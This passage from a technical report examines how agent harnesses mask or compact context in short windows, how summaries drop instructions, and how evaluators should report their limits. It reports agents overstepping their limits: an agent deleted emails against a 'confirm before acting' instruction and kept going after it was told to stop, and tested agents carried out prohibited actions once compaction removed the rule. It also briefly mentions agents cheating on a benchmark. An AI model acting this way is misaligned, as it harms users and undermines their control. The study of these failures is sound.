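| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0 | 24.6 | $0.51 | $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | $1.29 | $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | $0.41 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4 | 36.4 | $0.56 | $0.24 |

Masking old tool results cut the cost by more than half in four of the five cases, and summarising old steps with a model did no better overall. Most differences in problems solved were within the error margins of about four points. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, whose 4-point loss the study marks as statistically significant. The other reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, did slightly better with masking, but its runs were short, so there was little to remove and masking saved only 10% of the cost. The evidence that reasoning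 models can do without old tool results is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

The best value of M also depends on the harness. Lindenbauer and colleagues repeated the test on 50 problems with another agent, OpenHands. With M = 10, performance dropped sharply, and matched summarising only after they raised M to 58. SWE-agent removes from its history any retries after syntax errors, whereas OpenHands keeps them. The researchers suspect that this caused the drop, because ten steps of OpenHands then contain less useful information.

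These experiments used windows from 122K to a million tokens, and the aim was to save money. A 32K window couldn't hold 58 tool results of 1,000 tokens each, so M = 58 would be impossible, and even M = 10 takes up a lot of room. In the ledger, 13 steps of 1,800 tokens fit with the smallest reserve. If tool results make up 84% of each step, masking with M = 10 raises that to about 30 steps. If they make up 56%, as in Nguyen and colleagues' measurements, M = 10 allows only about 17 steps, and M = 3 allows about 26. Masking only slows the growth of the history, because the reasoning and tool calls still accumulate.

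### Results an agent can't fetch again

Masking suits coding agents partly because they can usually get a tool result a second time. Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding an error message that the agent had already seen. In all nine trials, the agent ran another command and got the same error. When the message stayed visible, it went straight to editing the code in all nine. Hiding the message added a step, and the error still ended up back in the window.

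An agent cannot always get a removed tool result back by repeating the call. A command that deletes temporary files and lists them will have nothing to list the second time. A live web page or a price quote may have changed, and the earlier text of an edited file is gone unless the project keeps old versions. Repeating a call that sends an email or charges a card would send a second email or charge the card again. SWE-bench tasks consist mostly of reading files, searching and running tests, all of which an agent can repeat. Lindenbauer and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to tasks with short tool results, where masking saves less.

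A fixed masking window treats all tool results alike. It hides a confirmation number that the agent cannot get again after ten steps, and it keeps the old contents of a recently read file in view after the agent has changed that file. A harness could instead keep the results of actions that change something and mask the results of reads and searches first.

With some hosted models, removing tool results may also cause the agent to lose its reasoning. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's Responses API drops reasoning when a developer edits earlier parts of the conversation, and masking an old tool result probably counts as an edit.

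Removing both reasoning and tool results is riskier than removing only one. Wang and colleagues deleted reasoning but kept every tool result, while Lindenbauer and colleagues did the reverse. In each case the agent still had some record of what it had learned, such as the contents of a file or its conclusion about the file. A very short window can force a harness to cut both kinds of record.

In the closest test of this, Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 40 tasks with full history and with three sliding windows, which keep only the most recent part of the history. The agent scored 67.5 with full history, 68.7 with the widest window, 62.1 with the middle one and 56.4 with the narrowest. With the narrowest window, it also used 56% more tokens than with full history, probably because it kept repeating work it could no longer see.

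## How compaction goes wrong

The sliding windows in the last test removed old steps without keeping a record. Most agent harnesses instead have a model summarize old steps before removing them. The agent can then work far beyond the length of its window, but what it does next depends heavily on the summary.

### One compaction, step by step

When the next request won't fit in the context window, the harness can send it anyway and let it fail, or drop the oldest turns until the rest fits. A harness can also summarise the older turns and keep the last few word for word, and it usually does this before the window is full. Other designs compact without a summary or let the model decide when to compact. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that common coding agents compact when the window is 90 to 95% full.

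Pi, the coding agent from Earendil, asks a model in a separate request to write a structured summary of the older messages. By default it keeps the latest 20,000 tokens unchanged, roughly 5 to 20 turns. That default would leave under 13,000 tokens of a 32K window for everything else, and it can't work in a 16K window.

Suppose an office agent has an 8,000-token context window and compacts when its context passes 6,500 tokens. The user asks for a reminder to every customer with an unpaid March invoice, and wants to read the drafts before anything is sent. The agent lists the invoices, compares them with the bank records and drafts the first reminder.

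| Part of the context | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The user's request | 100 | 0 |
| List of March invoices | 2,400 | 0 |
| Bank records | 1,800 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 100 |
| Latest step, with the first draft | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 6,700 | 2,500 |

The summary reads: "Goal: send reminders for unpaid March invoices. Done: found three unpaid invoices (7, 19 and 31), drafted the reminder for 7. Next: draft the other two and send all three." The next request contains the instructions, this summary and the latest step.

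The summary is right about the invoices, but it omits that customer 19 had already paid half, as the bank records showed, and that the user wanted to read the drafts first. The agent can recover the payment by reopening the bank records, if it has a reason to look, but the user's condition was only in the deleted message.

### A detail goes missing

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as a payment service and a phone's contact list. One task asks how much money the user has received from coworkers since a certain date. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had found 36 payments totalling 1,676 but hadn't yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary written at that point gave 1,676 as the answer.

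They restored the apps to their state at that moment and continued the task three times with the earlier context and three times with the summary. With the earlier context, the agent always looked up the contacts and gave the right answer, 786. With the summary, it immediately submitted 1,676 in two of the three runs. When they generated three new summaries with the same prompt, all three summaries repeated the mistake and all three runs failed.

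The payments and contacts were still in the apps, and a gap in the summary could have prompted the agent to search for them. But the summary presented an unfinished step as a result, so the agent usually had no reason to check.

This may be why saving the old context to a file doesn't help much. Salle and colleagues tried this on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers, and included the location of the complete history in each summary. Scores stayed about the same for two models with million-token windows, and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400K-token window.

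When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed within its margin of error. These tests used only three papers, with two runs each, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. But small models running locally usually write their own summaries, which may well be worse than those in most of these experiments.

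### Summaries of summaries

At the second compaction, the model usually merges the old summary with the newer messages. As with InftyThink's summaries, each rewrite can lose more.

Salle and colleagues measured how well compaction preserves rules on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The compaction prompt asked the model to keep constraints, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

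Part of that rise probably comes from which models reached the later compactions. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, so they probably account for most of the late summaries. That would raise the average even if no model's summaries got worse.

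The benchmark's scores did not reflect the loss, because its tests check whether the program works. The missing rules also don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

### Finished work gets repeated

An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, August 2026), looked at what agents do immediately after a compaction. The agents ran on MiniMax-M3 and used the compaction prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. At 590 compactions, the researchers restored the state of the apps and let the agent take up to five actions with either the summary or the context it replaced. They counted actions that an app rejected with an error and calls that exactly repeated an earlier one.

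With the summary, the agent made 0.108 more rejected calls at its first action, or about one extra per nine compactions. Repeated calls were only slightly more common at the first action, but they increased at the second and stayed higher after that. The agent probably tries to continue, finds that it lacks something such as a login, and goes back to get it.

Agents also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At the last decision in each run, the researchers sampled the next action ten times under three versions of the context. With a 2K budget, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had the summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest turns.

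Another test measured how much recent steps still influenced the agent after they were summarized. The researchers compared the probabilities of the agent's next actions with those under the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the recent steps stayed in full after the old summary, 0.233 when they were included in a new summary instead, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the new summary preserved only about 40% of the influence the recent steps had when kept in full.

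Summaries can cause extra work even when the agent succeeds. In one AppWorld task from the September study, the agent had to split an internet bill between roommates. It had already read the documentation for two login functions. The summary recorded this but left out the exact calls, so the agent opened the documentation again. Every run succeeded, but the agent took an average of 14 further steps with the summary and 9 without it.

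A harness can also fail to produce a summary. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the training of a 122-billion-parameter model for command-line tasks. In one training campaign, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested summary length didn't match the context budget. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limit.

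This wasn't a controlled comparison, and more turns don't always mean an agent has lost its memory. In T1's main training run, turns per task also doubled, from about 10 to 21, while its scores improved. But the repeated work is what you would expect from agents that couldn't see what they had already done.

Compaction can easily start too late in a short window, because the history and the summary must both fit in it. If a harness waits until the history reaches 30,000 tokens in a 32,768-token window and then asks for a 4,096-token summary, the request can't fit. The harness would have to compact before the history reaches about 28,000 tokens, and earlier if the model reasons before writing the summary.

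### Runs of the same task diverge

A single success rate can hide how unreliable an agent has become. Two other measures separate what an agent can do from what it does every time:

- pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs.
- pass^k is the share of tasks solved in all k runs.

Here is an invented example with four tasks and three runs of each.

| | Runs solved, full history | Runs solved, with compaction |
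|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 3 |
| Task B | 3 | 2 |
| Task C | 3 | 2 |
| Task D | 2 | 1 |
| Average success rate | 92% | 67% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 100% |
| pass^3 | 75% | 25% |

The agent can still solve every task, but the user can now rely on it for only one of the four.

The August study measured this on 147 AppWorld tasks. Success rates fell as the context budget shrank, even though an agent in AppWorld can query the apps again for almost anything it has seen. They fell more sharply on tasks that took more steps when the agent had its full history. The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 also widened.

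Summarising was clearly better than dropping the oldest turns only at the smallest budget, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% without. It did no better at 16K, 8K or 4K. The table shows where summaries help on a separate set of 168 test tasks with a 4,096-token budget. It gives percentages for MiniMax-M3, and the first four columns are averages over two runs.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | pass^2 | pass@2 |
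|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 95.6 | 87.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| Oldest turns dropped | 92.1 | 69.8 | 33.3 | 63.7 | 53.0 | 74.4 |
| OpenClaw's summary | 87.7 | 66.7 | 60.3 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 83.3 |
| Summary with revised prompt | 94.7 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 86.9 |

OpenClaw's summaries did slightly worse than dropping the oldest turns on easy and medium tasks but far better on hard tasks, probably because hard tasks depend more on early steps. Compared with keeping the full history, the summaries lowered pass^2 by 17.9 points and pass@2 by 10.7.

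The last row uses a compaction prompt that the researchers improved automatically. At each of 12 compactions, they generated three summaries and ranked them by how many rejected or repeated calls followed. A model read the best and worst summary from each set and rewrote the prompt. The resulting prompt contains facts about AppWorld, such as which app holds the user's contacts and how to call the function that ends a task. Some of the gain may therefore come from summaries passing these facts to the agent. That would help explain why another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 84.5% with this prompt, slightly more than its 82.7% with the full history.

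### Which compactions do the damage

The September study repeated the measurement with three runs per task, using GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 on 90 AppWorld tasks. As the window shrank, pass^3 fell much faster than pass@3, and the agents needed more steps.

Pass^3 can fall faster than pass@3 even if compaction has no special effect on consistency. If an agent solves a task with probability p in each independent run, pass^3 is p³ and pass@3 is 1 − (1 − p)³. A fall in p from 0.95 to 0.80 therefore lowers pass^3 from 86% to 51% but pass@3 only from nearly 100% to 99%. The faster fall in pass^3 does show that the damage is spread over many tasks that remain solvable, because both measures would have fallen by about the same amount if compaction had made some tasks impossible and not affected the rest.

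To find out which compactions cause the failures, the researchers used the method from the coworker example, which they call counterfactual continuation. They restore the environment to its state at a compaction, continue several times from the old context and several times from the summary, and allow no further compactions. The harm is

harm = success rate from the old context − success rate from the summary

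The average harms of the compactions in a run provably add up to the total loss in success rate compared with never compacting. If a typical run has three compactions with average harms of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, compaction lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points.

They applied this to 197 compactions, with nine continuations from each context. In 151 cases the summary led to more steps, but only 12 summaries added more than five. Only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Even in failed runs, 43 of the 67 compactions made no difference to the success rate. On this benchmark, a failed run is more likely to contain one or two bad summaries than a steady decline.

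The proposed remedy, PAIR, uses these measurements to improve the compaction prompt:

1. Run the training tasks with compaction and save the state at each one.
2. Continue once from the old context and once from the summary. Repeat this only for the half of the compactions that look most harmful, then for the worst half of those.
3. Keep the compactions that cut the success rate by at least 50 points or added at least five steps.
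4. Show a model both contexts and what followed, and have it revise the prompt without changing the summary's headings. Choose the best of five revisions by running whole tasks.

The revised prompt tells the summariser to keep every condition in the task exactly, to label unconfirmed conclusions as tentative, and to keep exact function calls. In the coworker task, all three new summaries noted that 1,676 was not yet confirmed as the total from coworkers, and all three runs succeeded. In the internet bill task, the average number of remaining steps fell from 14.7 to 10.7.

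The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on unseen tasks, with budgets of 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on the other two benchmarks.

| | Average success (%) | pass^3 (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, full history | 84.1 | 78.6 | 12.1 |
| AppWorld, OpenClaw's prompt | 78.6 | 68.5 | 17.0 |
| AppWorld, PAIR | 84.7 | 79.8 | 16.6 |
| OfficeBench, full history | 82.1 | 75.8 | 11.2 |
| OfficeBench, OpenClaw's prompt | 76.5 | 65.3 | 11.9 |
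| OfficeBench, PAIR | 81.1 | 70.5 | 11.9 |
| Tau²-Bench Retail, full history | 85.8 | 72.5 | 12.6 |
| Tau²-Bench Retail, OpenClaw's prompt | 74.2 | 55.0 | 13.0 |
| Tau²-Bench Retail, PAIR | 80.8 | 62.5 | 13.5 |

PAIR recovered the whole loss on AppWorld and about half of the lost consistency on the other two tests. It hardly reduced the extra steps on AppWorld, so the agent was still redoing work but recovering more often. The Tau² figures are rough because that test has only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points.

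Tuning the prompt took between 40 and 91 million tokens per setting. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a live inbox or a shop's database usually can't. Compaction didn't always save tokens, either. On AppWorld, PAIR used about as many tokens as keeping the full history when the summaries were counted, and on Tau² it used about 12% more.

### Lost instructions

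In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had started clearing out her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to "confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger a compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

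The evidence that compaction caused this is Yue's own account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages while it was already deleting emails. She eventually had to shut it down on the computer it was running on.

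Controlled tests make her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a similar inbox task with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

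The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had redefined the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which conflicted with the repeated instruction.

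In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents reliably refused a prohibited action, such as emailing someone outside the company, while the rule was in context, but carried it out once compaction had removed the rule. This pattern held across seven model families and four ways of compacting.

Estimates of how often instructions survive compaction vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, agent sessions and research sessions, and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. The tests used different models, and the inserted instructions often had little to do with the surrounding conversation, which makes them easier to leave out.

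Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. In the real sessions, they lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its own files what it was building, but rarely what it was told not to touch.

Each compaction is more likely to preserve instructions when the context is shorter. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues compacted 10,000 tokens of agent history, the better summarisers kept about 90% of the instructions, and that share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. But an agent with a short window compacts more often, so each instruction has to be carried through more summaries.

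One remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the model chose the one that followed the instruction 93 to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing. The list takes up little space, so it should suit a short window.

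A harness can also keep the first message intact by never summarising it, as Lindenbauer and colleagues' agents did, though this doesn't protect instructions the user gives later. Since the agent in the inbox test sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was in its context, a safer design for irreversible actions is a tool that can't run until the user approves.

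## How to test the effect of window size

A fair test runs the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, allows every run the same total number of tokens, and changes only the window. Few comparisons do this. The two iPhones in the developer's forum test, for example, ran different models. The harness alone can also change many results. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in two coding harnesses, and the outcomes differed on 12.4% of the tasks. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, but a study that used one harness for the short window and another for the long one couldn't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the window.

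### Four kinds of cap

Evaluators use the word "limit" for four different settings.

| Cap | What it limits | What usually happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request size | The input and reply of one call to the model | The call fails, or the harness drops old text |
| Compaction threshold | The history in use before the harness compacts | The harness shortens the history and the run continues |
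| Output limit | One response, reasoning included | The response stops, sometimes before any answer |
| Total tokens | All the calls in a run added together | The run ends and the evaluator scores what there is |

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports the request cap and the compaction threshold together, so "32K/24K" means a 32K-token limit with compaction at 24K. Reporting both is useful because neither number determines the other.

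In some harnesses, changing one limit also changes another. In VG and PS's software, the space reserved for the reply grows with the output limit, up to a quarter of the window, and a larger reserve lowers the compaction threshold. Their main experiment set no output limit, and compaction began at 22,410 tokens. Setting an output limit of 12,000 to give the model more room to reason would also have lowered that threshold to about 18,460.

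A session that runs out of room for reasoning can also be mistaken for one whose history has overflowed the window. VG and PS ran a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each, with no output limit. Of the 200 sessions without compaction, 102 ended because the reasoning in a single turn used up the rest of the window, and only 2 ended because the conversation had outgrown it. At the last successful turn, the median prompt was 17,800 tokens, just over a third of the window.

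A cap on total tokens penalizes agents that keep long histories, because every request counts the whole history again. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts all tokens by default, and an example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* allows 512,000 per task. If the context starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 1,800 per step, as in the ledger for a 32K window, the agent reaches that cap after about 22 requests, with 42,000 tokens in context. An agent that compacts its context to an average of 15,000 tokens gets about 34 requests. The agent with the short window could therefore do better even if its summaries were worse than the full history. Inspect can instead count only output tokens, or count each input token as a tenth of a token, which is close to the rate providers charge for cached input.

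Compaction may not run even when it is turned on, so two settings described as "with compaction" can differ in how often it runs. In a smaller test with a 56,320-token window, VG and PS set the threshold at 48,000 tokens, and compaction ran in only 4 of 50 sessions because most ended before reaching the threshold. With a threshold of 24,000 tokens, it ran in 20.

### Other differences between the runs

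Fixed instructions take up a larger share of a smaller window. For example, 4,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions fill 12% of a 32K window and 49% of an 8K window, so going from 32K to 8K leaves about a seventh as much room for everything else.

Compacted agents also tend to do more work. Lewis compared two versions of a harness in a 20,480-token window on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The first kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself. The second version solved 72 tasks and the first solved 43, but the second took 6,517 turns, compared with 3,280, and read about twice as many tokens. Much of the gain may come from being able to continue after the first version would have stopped. That helps someone who has only a 20K window, but it doesn't show that a shortened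 history is as useful to the model as a full one.

Time limits have the opposite effect. Without one, compaction raised the success rate in VG and PS's long sessions from 41% to 53%. When they stopped sessions after 60 turns or 45 minutes, the agent solved 63 of 120 without compaction and 59 with it. The median summary took 161 seconds because the same reasoning model wrote it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of compaction methods, found that most failures after compaction were agents exhausting their budgets. A compaction method's score therefore depends partly on how much the test lets an agent do after compaction.

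How you count unfinished runs can change a score more than the window size does. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed, 25 give a wrong answer and 45 stop at a limit. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a score of 30%, while dropping them gives 55%. Dropping them also favours the window with more unfinished runs, since the runs that hit a limit are usually on harder tasks. Lewis kept only the 169 of 187 tasks that had complete results from both versions within 480 seconds, so his scores don't cover tasks that needed longer.

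Compaction lowers cost by shortening later requests, but it also adds cost because the summary takes an extra call and the machine has to recompute the cache for everything after the edited text. In VG and PS's main test, these effects nearly cancelled out, with 108.4 million tokens used without compaction and 108.7 million with it, though compaction used 13% fewer tokens per solved task. Belcak and colleagues report much larger savings, but they estimated them from how fast servers can run at each window size, so a customer paying a fixed price per token would not get the full savings.

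The order of the runs matters too. Lewis tested the three window sizes in this study one after another, and notes that changes made between tests could partly explain the differences in results. Alternating between window sizes would avoid this.

### Shrinking the window to imitate longer tasks

Few good test tasks overflow a window of 256K tokens, so researchers often give an agent shorter tasks in a smaller window. They try to reproduce context pressure, the ratio of the tokens a task needs to the tokens the window holds. A task that needs 60,000 tokens puts a pressure of 1.8 on a 32K window, and so does one that needs 480,000 tokens on a 256K window.

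The two situations are still quite different. At 1,800 tokens per step, the short task takes about 33 steps and the long one about 267, so the long task has far more chances for a mistake. A nearly full 256K window may also suffer from context rot, a fall in accuracy as the window fills, which would affect a 32K window less. Small windows have a different problem, because a test log of 10,000 tokens takes up 4% of a 256K window but doesn't fit in an 8K window. Shrinking the window can therefore make the effect of longer tasks look too small or too large.

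*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study with budgets from 8K to 512K, acknowledges that this is only a proxy. When a request exceeded the budget, the harness removed the oldest events and retried, counting the run as a wrong answer after three failures. Its authors point out that removing events can itself affect the scores.

A test also needs runs that use enough context to reach the limit. When Belcak and colleagues ran GPT 5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified at 48K/36K, the median run peaked at 22K tokens. This means at least half of the runs never compacted, so they can't be used to measure the effect of compaction. Lewis checks for this problem by counting how many full-history runs fill the window, and found that under 1% did at 262,144 tokens.

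VG and PS deal with it by separating out the pairs of runs in which either agent's prompt crossed the threshold. Selecting only the runs that compacted would mostly compare hard tasks with easy ones, because an agent that solves a task quickly never compacts. The remaining short sessions are a check on the method. Compaction never ran in them, so the two versions should perform about the same if nothing else differed, and they solved 44 and 45 of 98.

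### How large a gap has to be

If a model answers n questions once each and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here are two comparisons from Devoto and colleagues' 90-question test, treated as if each score came from one run.

| Scores | Standard errors (points) | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
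|---|---|---|---|
| 21% and 56% | 4.3 and 5.2 | 35 | 6.8 |
| 52% and 57% | 5.3 and 5.2 | 5 | 7.4 |

The 35-point gap is five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 5-point gap is smaller than its standard error, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two settings were equally good. Devoto and colleagues plot averages over repeated runs, so the real standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, but the repeated runs don't add questions. Detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time would take about 1,550 questions per setting.

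Giving both settings the same questions and comparing results question by question reduces the number of questions needed. If the two settings disagree on a fifth of the questions, about 620 are enough. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions where both succeed or both fail. In VG and PS's long sessions, 21 pairs succeeded only with compaction and 9 only without. If compaction made no difference, these 30 pairs would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would happen 4.3% of the time. But each task appears twice, and two runs of one task tend to agree, so VG and PS also resampled whole tasks, which put the gain between 1.6 and 23 points.

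Trying several settings and reporting the best one inflates the result. Belcak and colleagues compare full history with the best of four compaction settings on SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is 2 points. If four settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about 2 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of tasks and measuring its success rate on another.

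A single run per task also can't measure pass^k. For tests with several runs per task, NIST, the US standards agency, suggests generalised linear mixed models, which can separate question difficulty from the randomness of the runs.

### What evaluators report

An evaluator using Inspect's defaults can easily miss a window limit. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, Inspect's standard agent stops when the window is full unless the evaluator turns on truncation or compaction. The run is still scored, and UK AISI notes that runs ended by a limit are nearly always marked incorrect. When compaction is on, it starts at 90% of the window by default. Inspect looks up the window size in its own database and, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*, assumes 128,000 tokens for a model it doesn't recognise. An unrecognised model running in a 32K window would then have a threshold of 115,200 tokens and overflow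 long before compacting, unless the evaluator set the threshold by hand.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, with token and time limits and a check that the token budget was sufficient. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the budget was 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Raising it to 32 million for Opus in Claude Code barely changed the result. This is good evidence that the total-token cap wasn't limiting that agent's performance, but it doesn't test the effect of window size. Neither document gives the window size, the compaction threshold or the compaction method.

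UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found a large effect of total tokens in tests of hacking skills. Models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to keep working in a fixed window. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. UK AISI asks evaluators to publish their token, turn, cost and time limits, and says that reporting practice is inconsistent. It doesn't ask them to publish the window size or compaction method, and it doesn't give the window size or compaction threshold for its own tests.

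*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths, and tells evaluators to record the provider and any known serving details. It formally excludes tests of agents, where the window matters most. Leaderboards and model cards use incompatible formats and often omit settings that readers need to interpret a score.

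Without these details, readers may mistake a failure caused by the limit for a lack of ability, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. In the example with 100 runs, the reported 30% is a lower bound on the success rate, which would be 75% if every unfinished run had succeeded under a higher limit. The evaluator can narrow that range by rerunning the unfinished tasks, raising one limit at a time. This matters most in safety testing, where a model that seems unable to do something dangerous may have just hit a limit.

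A report should therefore state:

- the model version, the provider and the window as served
- the harness and the size of its fixed instructions
- the request cap, compaction threshold, output limit and total-token cap, along with any turn, time or cost limit
- what compaction removes, what it keeps and which model writes the summaries
- how many runs compacted, how many hit each limit, and how the evaluator scored them
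- the number of tasks and runs, the margin of error, and the tokens used per solved task

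## Coding and terminal tasks as the window shrinks

Several strong models fix almost as many software bugs with 16,000 tokens of context as with 200,000. At 8,000 tokens most of them do worse, and some smaller models fail well before that. Part of the difference comes from how the harness compacts the history.

### Compacting without a summary

Nguyen and colleagues compact by fixed rules instead of asking a model for a summary. Their method, CliffCompaction, lets the history grow to a threshold. The harness then does three things:

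1. It keeps the instructions, the task description and the latest few turns in full.
2. In the older turns, it cuts each passage of reasoning to 300 characters and each tool call to a short signature, usually the first 150 characters of the command. It keeps tool results of up to 500 characters and deletes longer ones.
3. It deletes everything the previous compaction had kept.

Here is an invented example, in which an agent is repairing a date parser.

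| In the history | After compaction |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, 900 characters | The first 300 characters |
| A command that opens `dates.py`, and the file's 14,000 characters | The command |
| A search for `parse_date`, and three matching lines | The command and the three lines |
| A command that writes a 5,000-character test file | The first 150 characters, including the file's name |
| The latest turns | All of them |

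The agent can see that it opened `dates.py`, so it knows where to look if it needs the contents again. If S is the context, C the compacted block and L the turns since the last compaction, then

Sₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + Lₜ

Cₜ = compact(Lₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + Lₜ₊₁

The old block Cₜ₋₁ is missing from the second line, so a detail leaves the context after two compactions unless the agent repeats it in the meantime. The context shrinks to roughly the same size each time, which gives the method its name.

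Nguyen and colleagues describe the choice in terms of compaction precision, which is how faithful the surviving text is to the original, and compaction recall, which is how much of the whole history remains available after many compactions. A chain of summaries has high recall because a fact from the first hour can survive to the last, but low precision because each rewrite can distort that fact. CliffCompaction has high precision and low recall.

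They argue that precision matters more because a mostly correct summary gives the agent no reason to check the source, as in the AppWorld run where the agent submitted 1,676 as the coworkers' total. To test this, they counted how often agents reread files. The table compares four methods with Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified at 16K. With its full history, the agent averaged 36.7 steps, 10.9 file rereads and a cost of $0.24 per task.

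| Method | Extra steps | Extra rereads | Solved (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns | over 4 | 3.8 | 72.8 ± 2.4 | $0.26 |
| Summarise | 1.3 | 2.4 | 70.3 ± 1.0 | $0.18 |
| Clear old tool results, then summarise | over 4 | 4.7 | 71.0 ± 0.7 | $0.20 |
| CliffCompaction | over 4 | 5.0 | 71.3 ± 0.5 | $0.19 |

Agents with summaries reread less and opened fewer new files. Any resulting loss in solved tasks was small, since all four scores are within 2.6 points of each other. Dropping the oldest turns scored highest. It also cost the most, because it invalidates the cache at nearly every step, whereas CliffCompaction does so only when it compacts.

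### SWE-bench Verified down to 8K

The main sweep used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness with no compaction of its own. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with CliffCompaction at each threshold.

| Model | Full context | 32K | 16K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.9 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.1 | 71.9 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |
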